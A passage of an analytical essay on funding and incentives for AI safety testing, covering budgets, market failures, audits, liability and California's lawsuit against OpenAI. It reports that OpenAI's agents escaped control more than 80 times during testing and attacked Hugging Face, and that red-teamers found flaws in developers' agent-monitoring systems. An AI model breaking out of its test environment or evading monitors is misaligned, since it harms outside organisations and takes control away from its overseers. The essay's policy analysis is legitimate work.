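METR's 2024 income in the table below comes from its tax filing, as CNBC (2026) reports. METR announced the 2026 commitments in its *Updates*. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) gives the size of a grant for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND. A 2025 call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gives the size of grant it expected to make.

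Gray Swan and Judgment Labs appear beside Vals AI. Gray Swan tests the security of models, and RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports its Series A, usually a company's first large round from professional investors. Judgment Labs sells tools that firms use to test their own agents, and its figure comes from TechIntelPro's *Judgment Labs Closes $32M for AI Agent Improvement Platform* (2026). The budget figure for AISI, the British institute, is from its parent ministry, DSIT (2025), and the figure for CAISI, its US counterpart, is from a letter by House members (2026).

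The last row is capital spending, which pays for long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The total comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) and was calculated after the first-quarter results.

| Recipient or spender, and date | Amount | What is counted |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 | \$13.6 million | Contributions in one year |
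| Canary, October 2024 | About \$38 million | A philanthropic grant, about \$17 million of it for METR |
| Open Philanthropy's call, 2025 | \$0.2 million to \$5 million | The expected size of one grant, lasting six months to two years |
| METR, six months to August 2026 | About \$71 million | Money that donors have promised |
| Vals AI, August 2026 | \$40 million | Investment in exchange for shares |
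| Gray Swan, Series A | \$40 million | Investment in exchange for shares |
| Judgment Labs, May 2026 | \$32 million | Investment in exchange for shares, two rounds together |
| AISI, 2026/27 | £60 million (about \$80 million) | Planned public budget for research as well as testing |
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | \$10 million | Public money allocated by Congress |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | About \$725 billion | Planned capital spending for all purposes |

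Adding up the testing rows would count some money twice. METR lists AISI among its funders, and METR's contributions may include part of the Canary grant. The rows also mix investments and donations. Investors in Vals AI bought part of a company valued at \$400 million and hope to profit, whereas METR's donors get no financial return.

DSIT had planned to hold AISI's budget at £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain its current work. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million (\$161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If AISI receives this over three years, its annual budget will rise to £100 million. AISI also has priority access, not counted in its budget, to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion.

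Published figures for CAISI's budget range from \$10 million to about \$15 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives \$11 million for 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gets about \$15 million by including half of a two-year federal loan. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) uses the \$10 million allocation, which it puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) criticized the US for announcing less for its institute than the UK, the EU, Canada or Singapore had for theirs, and the allocation hasn't risen since.

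The administration has asked Congress for \$28 million for CAISI in 2027, although the same request would cut the budget of its parent agency, NIST, by 28%, excluding projects added by members of Congress. A House bill would provide \$20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to \$100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

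### One ratio and its limits

Dividing the capital spending by the money promised to METR gives

$$\frac{\$725 \text{ billion}}{\$71 \text{ million}} \approx 10{,}200 .$$

The four companies therefore plan to spend about \$10,200 for every dollar that donors promised to METR. This ratio is a poor comparison of spending on capability and on testing. Data centres last for years, and companies use them to store ordinary files, answer customers' requests and run tests as well as to train models. METR spends mostly on salaries, and its donors may deliver the \$71 million over several years. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models METR examines most closely, aren't among the four companies, though they rent computing from some of them.

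A fairer ratio would compare what a developer spends on improving its models, including staff and computing, with what it spends on testing them. Nobody outside the companies can calculate it, because developers don't publish what they spend on internal testing.

The share of the \$725 billion that goes to testing is unknown, but 1% would be \$7.25 billion, about a hundred times METR's commitments. The share is hard to estimate partly because it is unclear what counts as testing. Krishnan describes AI development as a cycle in which developers choose a measurable goal, find where the model falls short, and improve it. A developer that scores its coding agent every night during training is testing it, but it does so to make the agent more capable.

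Companies' partial disclosures give little information about spending on testing. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that share. The promise also covered research in general, not testing in particular. Anthropic says it will pay directly for evaluators from Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture, but the announcement CNBC quotes doesn't include a price.

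Developers also bear some of the cost of outside tests. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses large numbers of free tokens from them. Its tests therefore cost more than its accounts show, and the difference is included in the developers' own costs.

### Tests that investors do pay for

The best evidence against Krishnan's claim is the market for training environments. Like a benchmark for agents, an environment consists of a task, a place to attempt it and a program that grades the attempt. An evaluator might score a coding agent on repairing the export of old records. A developer could train the agent on the same task by having it make many attempts and adjusting the model's parameters to make the successful ones more likely.

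Developers are willing to spend heavily on environments for training AI agents. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025) cites a report by The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than \$1 billion on them over the following year. That sum is 14 times METR's commitments, but the report doesn't show what Anthropic went on to spend.

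Some of this money benefits testing. A model trained with a faulty grader can learn to exploit the fault, so developers have a reason to pay for graders that are hard to exploit. The people who learn to build these graders can also build better benchmarks. But an environment stops being a fair test once the model has trained on it, so a billion dollars spent on environments could still leave an outside evaluator with no new tasks.

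Companies also pay to find out whether AI products work for them. Judgment Labs' customers use its tools to evaluate and monitor agents already in service. Krishnan reports that Vals AI's revenue is eight times what it was in all of 2025, and CNBC reports that its staff has grown from eight to about 30 this year. The venture capital firm a16z led the investment in Vals AI. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), written at the firm, says this was because public benchmarks wear out or leak into training data, and most users now care more about whether a model is improving at what they need. LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, raised even more. It took in \$150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of \$1.7 billion, according to TechCrunch.

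Investors will fund a test if it improves a model or helps a customer choose one, so testing in general isn't short of money. They will also fund some safety work, such as Gray Swan's, because its customers need protection from attackers. Eleven recent system cards for leading models list Gray Swan as a security evaluator. Vals AI has begun to publish benchmarks for severe risks.

Tests that are both independent and aimed at harms to people other than the customer receive the least funding. A bank that buys a coding agent wants to know whether it writes good code, but has much less reason to pay for a study of whether the same model might evade its developer's controls. Donors and governments pay for most of that work, and the amounts in the table are small even compared with the one reported budget for training environments.

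### Whether more money would help

The results of a little extra testing are better evidence of whether safety testing is underfunded than the size of its budget. METR's *Updates* report that a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, also in three weeks.

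At 40 hours a week and \$150 an hour, the first exercise would have cost

$$3 \times 40 \times \$150 = \$18{,}000$$

in labour. If so little work still exposes flaws in the systems that are meant to catch misbehaving agents, the companies have probably been doing too little of it. The calculation leaves out computing, preparation and the time of Anthropic's own staff, and later exercises may find less once the companies have fixed the easiest flaws. But the true cost could be ten times higher and still be trivial for either company.

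METR may no longer be short of money. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR estimated that its three main lines of work could each make excellent use of about \$5 million in 2026, or about \$15 million in total. By August, donors had promised almost five times that total. METR's plans have also grown, and now include investigating incidents and tracking whether AI is speeding up its own development. Less well-known evaluators may still struggle. Kevin Werbach, who leads a laboratory on accountable AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field as a whole is "not robust enough right now".

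### Finding and keeping evaluators

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands of people. METR is placing six people at Anthropic, and if all six are full-time staff, that one assignment occupies at least 12% of METR's full-time workforce.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the government finds it especially hard to recruit people who can test AI models, because they could easily earn more at a company. Pay can't be the whole explanation, because AISI is also a government body and has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer puts AISI's total staff at more than three times CAISI's.

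CAISI has also had political trouble. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer. The Associated Press reports that his successor resigned within months, that other staff have left, and that the centre has no permanent head. A larger budget would let CAISI offer more jobs, but good candidates may hesitate to take them.

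METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the opposite experience, attributing a series of good hires to strong interest from candidates and generous donors. METR was writing for those donors, so it had a reason to sound positive. Still, its success in hiring is evidence against a general shortage of people willing to test AI for less than a developer would pay them.

### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

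The US military's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an independent office that oversees operational testing of new weapons, including those that use AI. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered drastic cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts on the grounds that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons.

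| What is counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| People in post, civilian and military | About 94 | 46 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |

The cut to the Pentagon's testing office is 76% of authorised posts but 51% of filled ones, because many posts were already empty. The 46 remaining positions are for 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The office also lost most of its contract staff, between 100 and 200 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) puts the budget cut at almost 80%. Hegseth expected to save \$300 million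 a year, more than four times what METR's donors promised in 2026.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the cuts had reduced the capacity of the Pentagon's test office to oversee tests. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The remaining staff told GAO they were responsible for more programmes, often outside their fields, and that the test office lacked expertise in electronic warfare.

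The shorter oversight list is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because some programmes left it after they finished testing, merged or were cancelled. The office removed others, though, because it judged that they no longer needed oversight. GAO warned that weapons might now reach troops with undocumented faults, but it didn't identify a case of this happening. Hegseth has openly accepted some of that risk. In November 2025 he announced that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", reasoning that troops are in more danger when new weapons arrive late.

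A second Pentagon office has the job of making sure the military uses AI responsibly. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Two months later, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during another reorganisation.

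## Why private investors favour capability, and what could change that

The argument that companies have too little reason to pay for testing predates ChatGPT. In June 2019, Colonel Stoney Trent, then chief of operations at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told a conference that commercial groups are "poorly incentivized for rigorous testing" because they see it as a business risk (C4ISRNET, *How industry can build better AI for the military*). He had spent about three months talking to some 20 AI companies (MeriTalk, *JAIC Uses Private Industry as AI Resource*), so this was an informed impression, not a measurement. Trent wanted the Pentagon to create incentives for better testing, because the military may have few chances to find a weapon's faults before a war.

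Better-known defence documents followed in 2020 and 2021. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress set up in 2018, had already named TEVV research as a priority for federal funding. Its *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020) urged the Pentagon to keep supporting that research, mainly for the technical reason that different AI methods need different kinds of testing, many of which still require a lot of research. The commission's 2021 final report also called for more federal research, and *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, NSCAI's summary of the report's chapter on testing, calls for "an entirely new type of TEVV". In *Building Trust Through Testing* (2020), Flournoy, Chefitz and Haines argued that better testing would increase trust in military AI and so speed up its deployment. They wanted the Pentagon to invest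 in the research together with industry and academia.

These are good arguments that the military needed better tests, but they don't show that private investors would fail to fund them. If testing speeds up deployment, companies should be willing to pay for it. Watney (2023) gave an economic reason for underinvestment in his testimony to Congress, *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, which blamed "market failures" for robustness and security progressing more slowly than capability. A market failure occurs when each firm acts sensibly in its own interest but the result is worse for society than another available outcome. Several such failures could apply to testing.

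### Methods that rivals can copy

Suppose a new method for testing coding agents costs \$5 million to develop and would save each of ten developers \$1 million. It is worth \$10 million in total, but the developer that invents and publishes it saves only \$1 million. Charging the other nine is difficult, because they can copy the idea once they know it.

Some widely used testing tools come from organisations that don't need to profit from them. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, and university researchers built SWE-bench. Companies contribute too. OpenAI launched a grant programme for defensive cybersecurity in 2023 with \$1 million, but Watney considered this orders of magnitude too small to influence research. He proposed that government, philanthropists and companies share the cost of such work.

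However, rivals can copy capability research too. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and Google's competitors built their businesses on it. Companies kept spending on capability, so copying alone can't explain why they favour capability over testing. A developer can charge for a better model until rivals copy it, but it earns more from a better test only if customers notice that its product has improved.

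### What a buyer can see

George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example was used cars, but the argument also fits coding agents. In a hypothetical market, half the agents on sale are thoroughly tested and worth \$100 a month to a customer, and half are untested and worth \$60. A tested agent costs \$85 a month to supply, and an untested one costs \$50.

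A customer who can't tell tested agents from untested ones will pay at most the average value, \$80. Sellers of tested agents then lose \$5 a month on each customer, so they stop testing or leave the market. Once customers realise that only untested agents remain, they pay no more than \$60. Nobody sells tested agents any more, even though a customer who values one at \$100 and a seller who can supply it for \$85 would both gain from a sale.

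Buyers can check an agent's capability much more easily than its reliability. A customer can give the agent ten repairs in an afternoon and count how many work, but would need 30,000 tasks without a wrong deletion to show that it deletes the wrong file less than once in 10,000 tasks. Companies also choose which results to publish. Watney told Congress that they publicise, or even create, benchmarks that make their own models look good. Hospitals had already bought Epic's first sepsis model when outside researchers, three years after its release, published an accuracy figure much lower than the company's.

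Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can make up for what buyers can't see. A company that sells a coding agent could promise to pay for any data the agent destroys, which costs less if the agent is well tested. Large customers can also pay a firm such as Vals AI to compare products. These solutions work best for faults that are common enough to trigger the guarantee or damage the brand. CNAS (2026) argues that some commercial strategies will lead users to demand more safety and others less. For example, a bank that signs a large contract can insist on seeing test results, while somebody who uses a free chatbot has little bargaining power.

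### Harm to people outside the sale

Even a perfectly informed customer has little reason to pay for preventing harm to other people. Suppose \$10 million of testing would cut the chance of a \$2 billion accident by one percentage point, from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is

$$0.01 \times \$2 \text{ billion} = \$20 \text{ million} ,$$

so society gains twice what the testing costs. But if the developer would bear only 10% of the loss, its own expected saving is \$2 million, and it declines to spend \$10 million. If it bears a share $s$ of the loss, the testing pays for itself only when

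$$s \times \$20 \text{ million} \ge \$10 \text{ million}, \quad \text{or} \quad s \ge 50\% .$$

Making the developer legally responsible for the whole loss may not be enough. A start-up with \$300 million in assets can't lose more than that, which is 15% of the damage, so it still saves only \$3 million by testing. The example also assumes that somebody knows how much the testing reduces the risk, but such small probabilities are very hard to measure. If the true reduction were 0.4 percentage points, testing would save society \$8 million, and the developer would be right to decline it.

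The attack on Hugging Face is a clear case of harm to an outsider, since Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. But a developer can also lose far more than its victims do. Cruise's driverless taxi programme shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, which cost Cruise far more than any likely compensation for one injury. A company that could lose that much has ample reason to test. The incentive is weaker when nobody can trace the harm to a particular developer, as when a criminal uses a freely downloadable model and leaves no record of which one.

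### The cost of waiting

Testing also delays release. If a developer's new model would bring in an extra \$50 million a week while it leads the market, four weeks of testing would cost \$200 million in lost sales, on top of the \$10 million testing bill. Even a developer that had to pay for the whole accident would skip the tests, because they would cost \$210 million and save \$20 million.

Most of that \$200 million goes to rivals and isn't lost to society, because customers who can't buy the new model buy a rival's instead. Society loses because customers use a slightly worse model for four weeks. If that costs them \$5 million, the total cost to society is \$15 million, which is still less than the \$20 million benefit of testing. If every developer had to wait four weeks, no company would lose its place to a rival by testing. This is the best economic argument for making tests compulsory,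 but it fails if a competitor in another country can ignore the rule.

SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation but don't prove that OpenAI hurried for the sake of sales. Companies do sometimes accept delays. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, but by then its agents had attacked another company, which made the risk hard to ignore. Developers can also do some testing while they prepare other parts of a release, which makes the delay shorter than the test.

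### Few customers and short-lived tests

An independent evaluator of frontier models is a risky investment because it has few potential customers. If it has five clients that each pay the same amount, losing one cuts its revenue by 20%, and there may be nobody to replace that client. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn that evaluators who need repeat business from AI companies have a reason to produce favourable results, and that uncertainty about legal liability could push evaluators into exploitative contracts. Some of these researchers work for evaluators or government institutes that would benefit from the public support they recommend, but the conflict of interest they describe among evaluators is real.

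Evaluators can instead sell to businesses that use AI, as Gray Swan and Vals AI do, but they will then mostly test what those customers care about.

Tests also lose their value quickly. A \$1 million benchmark costs \$200,000 a year if it stays useful for five years, but about \$860,000 a year if it lasts only 14 months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did. Leading models are also soon overtaken, but investors still pay for them. Antivirus companies have built a steady business on products that need constant updating, so a short life could be an advantage to an evaluator whose customers are willing to keep paying.

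Rapid ageing and copying therefore affect models about as much as they affect tests. Investors more likely favour capability because buyers can see it more easily than safety, and because other people bear much of the harm from unsafe systems. Competition makes both problems worse, because a company that spends a month on safety work its customers can't see may lose them to a faster rival.

### The case that markets already reward testing

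Some evidence suggests that companies test well without being forced to. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that rapid commercial progress in AI had included "commensurate" progress in testing commercial products, such as driverless cars and chatbots. GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000) found that commercial firms used tests to expose problems earlier than the Pentagon programmes GAO visited. The firms checked a product's maturity at three set points, which helped them avoid having to rush to fix serious faults late in development.

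Flournoy's co-author Gabrielle Chefitz also recommended that the Pentagon learn from companies by borrowing their use of simulation and their standards for safety-critical systems, according to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*. She mentioned accidents with commercial self-driving vehicles as experiences the military might not want to repeat. Michael Richards of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told NIST that a good testing standard could support both competitiveness and public confidence in AI.

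The GAO comparison is good evidence that firms test carefully when they pay for their own late mistakes, but they may still underinvest in preventing harm to others. The National Academies compared testing with commercial needs, and added that military systems are more complex and consequential. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* likewise argues that benchmarks designed for commercial, academic or consumer use miss the complexities of defence. Commercial testing may therefore serve commercial customers well and still leave large gaps elsewhere.

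OpenAI has argued that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comparing AI safeguards to the better roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made driving safe enough for widespread use. The comparison is reasonable, but governments build most roads and enforce traffic laws, so it does little to show that the market alone would provide enough safety.

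### Liability and California's suit against OpenAI

Since the problems differ, no single remedy is likely to fix them all.

| Remedy | Main problem it addresses | Use for AI by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Outsiders bear the harm | Several suits against OpenAI; no ruling in California's |
| Insurance | Outsiders bear the harm, and small firms can't pay for it | Some voluntary policies |
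| Procurement rules | Buyers can't see safety | Proposals and pilots in US defence |
| Mandatory audits | Testing alone means falling behind | The European Commission can order evaluations |
| Pooled or public funding | Rivals copy methods, and tests wear out | Government institutes and a small industry fund |
| Licensed verification bodies | Buyers can't see safety | A proposal in California |

Liability increases the developer's share of the loss. In the worked example, a rule that raised the share from 10% to 60% would make the testing worth \$12 million to the developer, so the developer would pay the \$10 million for it.

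On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If he is right, the cost of waiting contributed to the attack, but so far this is only an allegation.

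IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains the state's two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it threatens a considerable number of people. The state supports the second claim by arguing that the possible harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. An economist would make a similar comparison.

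California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for \$2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation, the penalty would be \$200,000 per defendant, far less than a serious test programme costs. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the penalty would be \$2.5 billion per defendant. The lawsuit's effect on incentives therefore depends heavily on how the court counts violations and whether it orders the changes.

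Liability can also backfire. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A company that expects its own reports to appear in a lawsuit may look for problems less carefully or write less down. Courts and legislators could reduce this risk by treating a company more leniently if it reports an incident promptly, and more harshly if it should have tested and didn't.

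The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the reply of OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, that the suit singles out his company for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. A ruling against one developer would probably influence the others, but a rule covering them all from the start would be fairer and would not give OpenAI's rivals an advantage.

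At least eight US states had already sued OpenAI over alleged harm from ChatGPT. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued the company for allegedly failing to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026) reports that, days before California sued, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX and demanded a halt to further AI development.

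Revised EU legislation will extend product liability to software, including AI, from 9 December 2026. An injured person will not have to prove that the maker was negligent. The rules compensate only individuals, so a business whose records the coding agent destroyed would still have to rely on its contract.

### Insurance and procurement

An insurer that pays for accidents has its own reason to want good tests. If the 2% and 1% in the worked example are yearly risks, testing reduces the expected payout from \$40 million to \$20 million a year. An insurer that trusted the results could lower the premium by almost \$20 million, so the developer would be willing to pay \$10 million for the testing. Car insurers already fund such work through IIHS, whose trials exposed the problem with reflective clothing.

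But developers won't buy insurance against losses they don't have to pay for, so insurance depends on liability. A law can also require minimum cover, as most countries do for drivers. This would help when a start-up has too few assets to compensate its victims.

Insurance for AI agents is also hard to price. Car insurers have records of millions of crashes, but nobody has comparable records of accidents caused by AI agents. One faulty model could also harm thousands of customers at once, whereas car crashes mostly happen independently. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover some losses from faulty AI tools, but later that year several large US insurers sought permission to exclude AI from some of their business policies. Insurers may cover the coding agent's ordinary mistakes long before they cover a catastrophe.

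Large customers can instead refuse to buy anything without adequate test results. Trent wanted the Pentagon to do roughly this. NSCAI recommended that the Pentagon build test beds for commercial AI products that could serve its missions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes using safety benchmarks to screen out weak systems before purchase. Buyers would spend less on this if they shared results. In 2020, NSCAI found that military researchers could wait months for security approval of software that another part of the department had already approved, and it recommended that officials accept each other's approvals by default.

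Procurement rules can require only as much testing as the buyer wants. The Pentagon has since cut its own test office and accepted more risk in exchange for speed. A developer that earns most of its money from private customers could also stop selling to the government if the tests were too expensive. And a military buyer will mainly test whether a weapon works for its own troops, so its tests will miss much of the harm to others.

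### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A law requiring audits creates demand for evaluators and removes the disadvantage of being the only company to wait, but it doesn't guarantee honest audits. The best evidence comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

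Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. Roughly half kept the old system, in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers and the regulator changed four things for the others, which they selected at random:

- They assigned the auditors to factories at random.
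- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions.

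Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the old system's false reports came largely from bad incentives rather than a lack of skill. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the central pool. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audits.

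An AI regulator could easily copy the central pool, but the other changes would be harder. A second technician can check a chimney measurement by repeating it soon afterwards, but two evaluators may disagree about a model's risk for good reasons, and a wrong judgement may not be discovered for years. Random assignment also requires enough competent evaluators. If only two organisations can investigate a developer's monitoring properly, choosing between them at random makes little difference.

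Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when companies keep the right to choose who assesses them. These agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors used to pay for the grades, but since the early 1970s the main agencies have charged the borrowers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared ratings from Moody's, which switched first, with those from Standard & Poor's. While only Moody's charged borrowers, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers too.

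Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate securities made from thousands of home loans, and could take their business elsewhere if they expected a poor grade. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. This conflict of interest was one cause, and another was that the agencies relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. The agencies' need to protect their reputations didn't prevent the failure. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to such securities, but the final law required only a study of the idea, and banks still choose which agencies rate their securities.

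### Pooled money and licensed verifiers

Public or shared funding can pay for methods that no single company would develop, and for new tests when old ones stop being useful. The British and US institutes are the main examples for frontier models. In 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a fund of more than \$10 million for independent safety research.

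A public body can run the tests as well as pay for them. NIST has long tested face-recognition programs from many vendors and published the rankings. Watney wants something similar for language models, so that vendors compete on a test they didn't choose. The method works well for qualities with an agreed measure, such as how often a program confuses two faces, but less well for judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

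A government could license private certifiers to verify models, as California's legislators considered doing in 2025. It can supervise a few certifiers more easily than it can hire enough experts to examine every model itself. But if developers choose their own certifier, as borrowers choose a rating agency, licensing prevents leniency only if the government checks the certifiers' work and withdraws licences from lenient ones.

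Thurnherr and colleagues suggest ways to make evaluators less dependent on developers. A public institute could accredit evaluators, negotiate their access to models, and temporarily take on some of their legal liability. Developers could be required to register their internal safety tests before running them, which would make it harder to hide poor results. They cite nine case studies of auditing in other industries, where governments tended to be more involved when the risks were high and the information was sensitive. But too much government involvement may make audits less efficient, and an institute that controlled all testing would be a single point of failure if its budget were cut.

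A compulsory levy on developers could combine several of these ideas. If five developers each paid \$20 million a year, the levy would raise \$100 million annually, more than donors had promised METR by August 2026. A public body would use the money to pay evaluators and would assign them at random, so a developer that disliked a finding couldn't cut off their income. The developer could still refuse them access to its models unless the law required it. The European Commission can already appoint experts and demand access to a model, but no government has yet combined such powers over AI with a common fund and random assignment.
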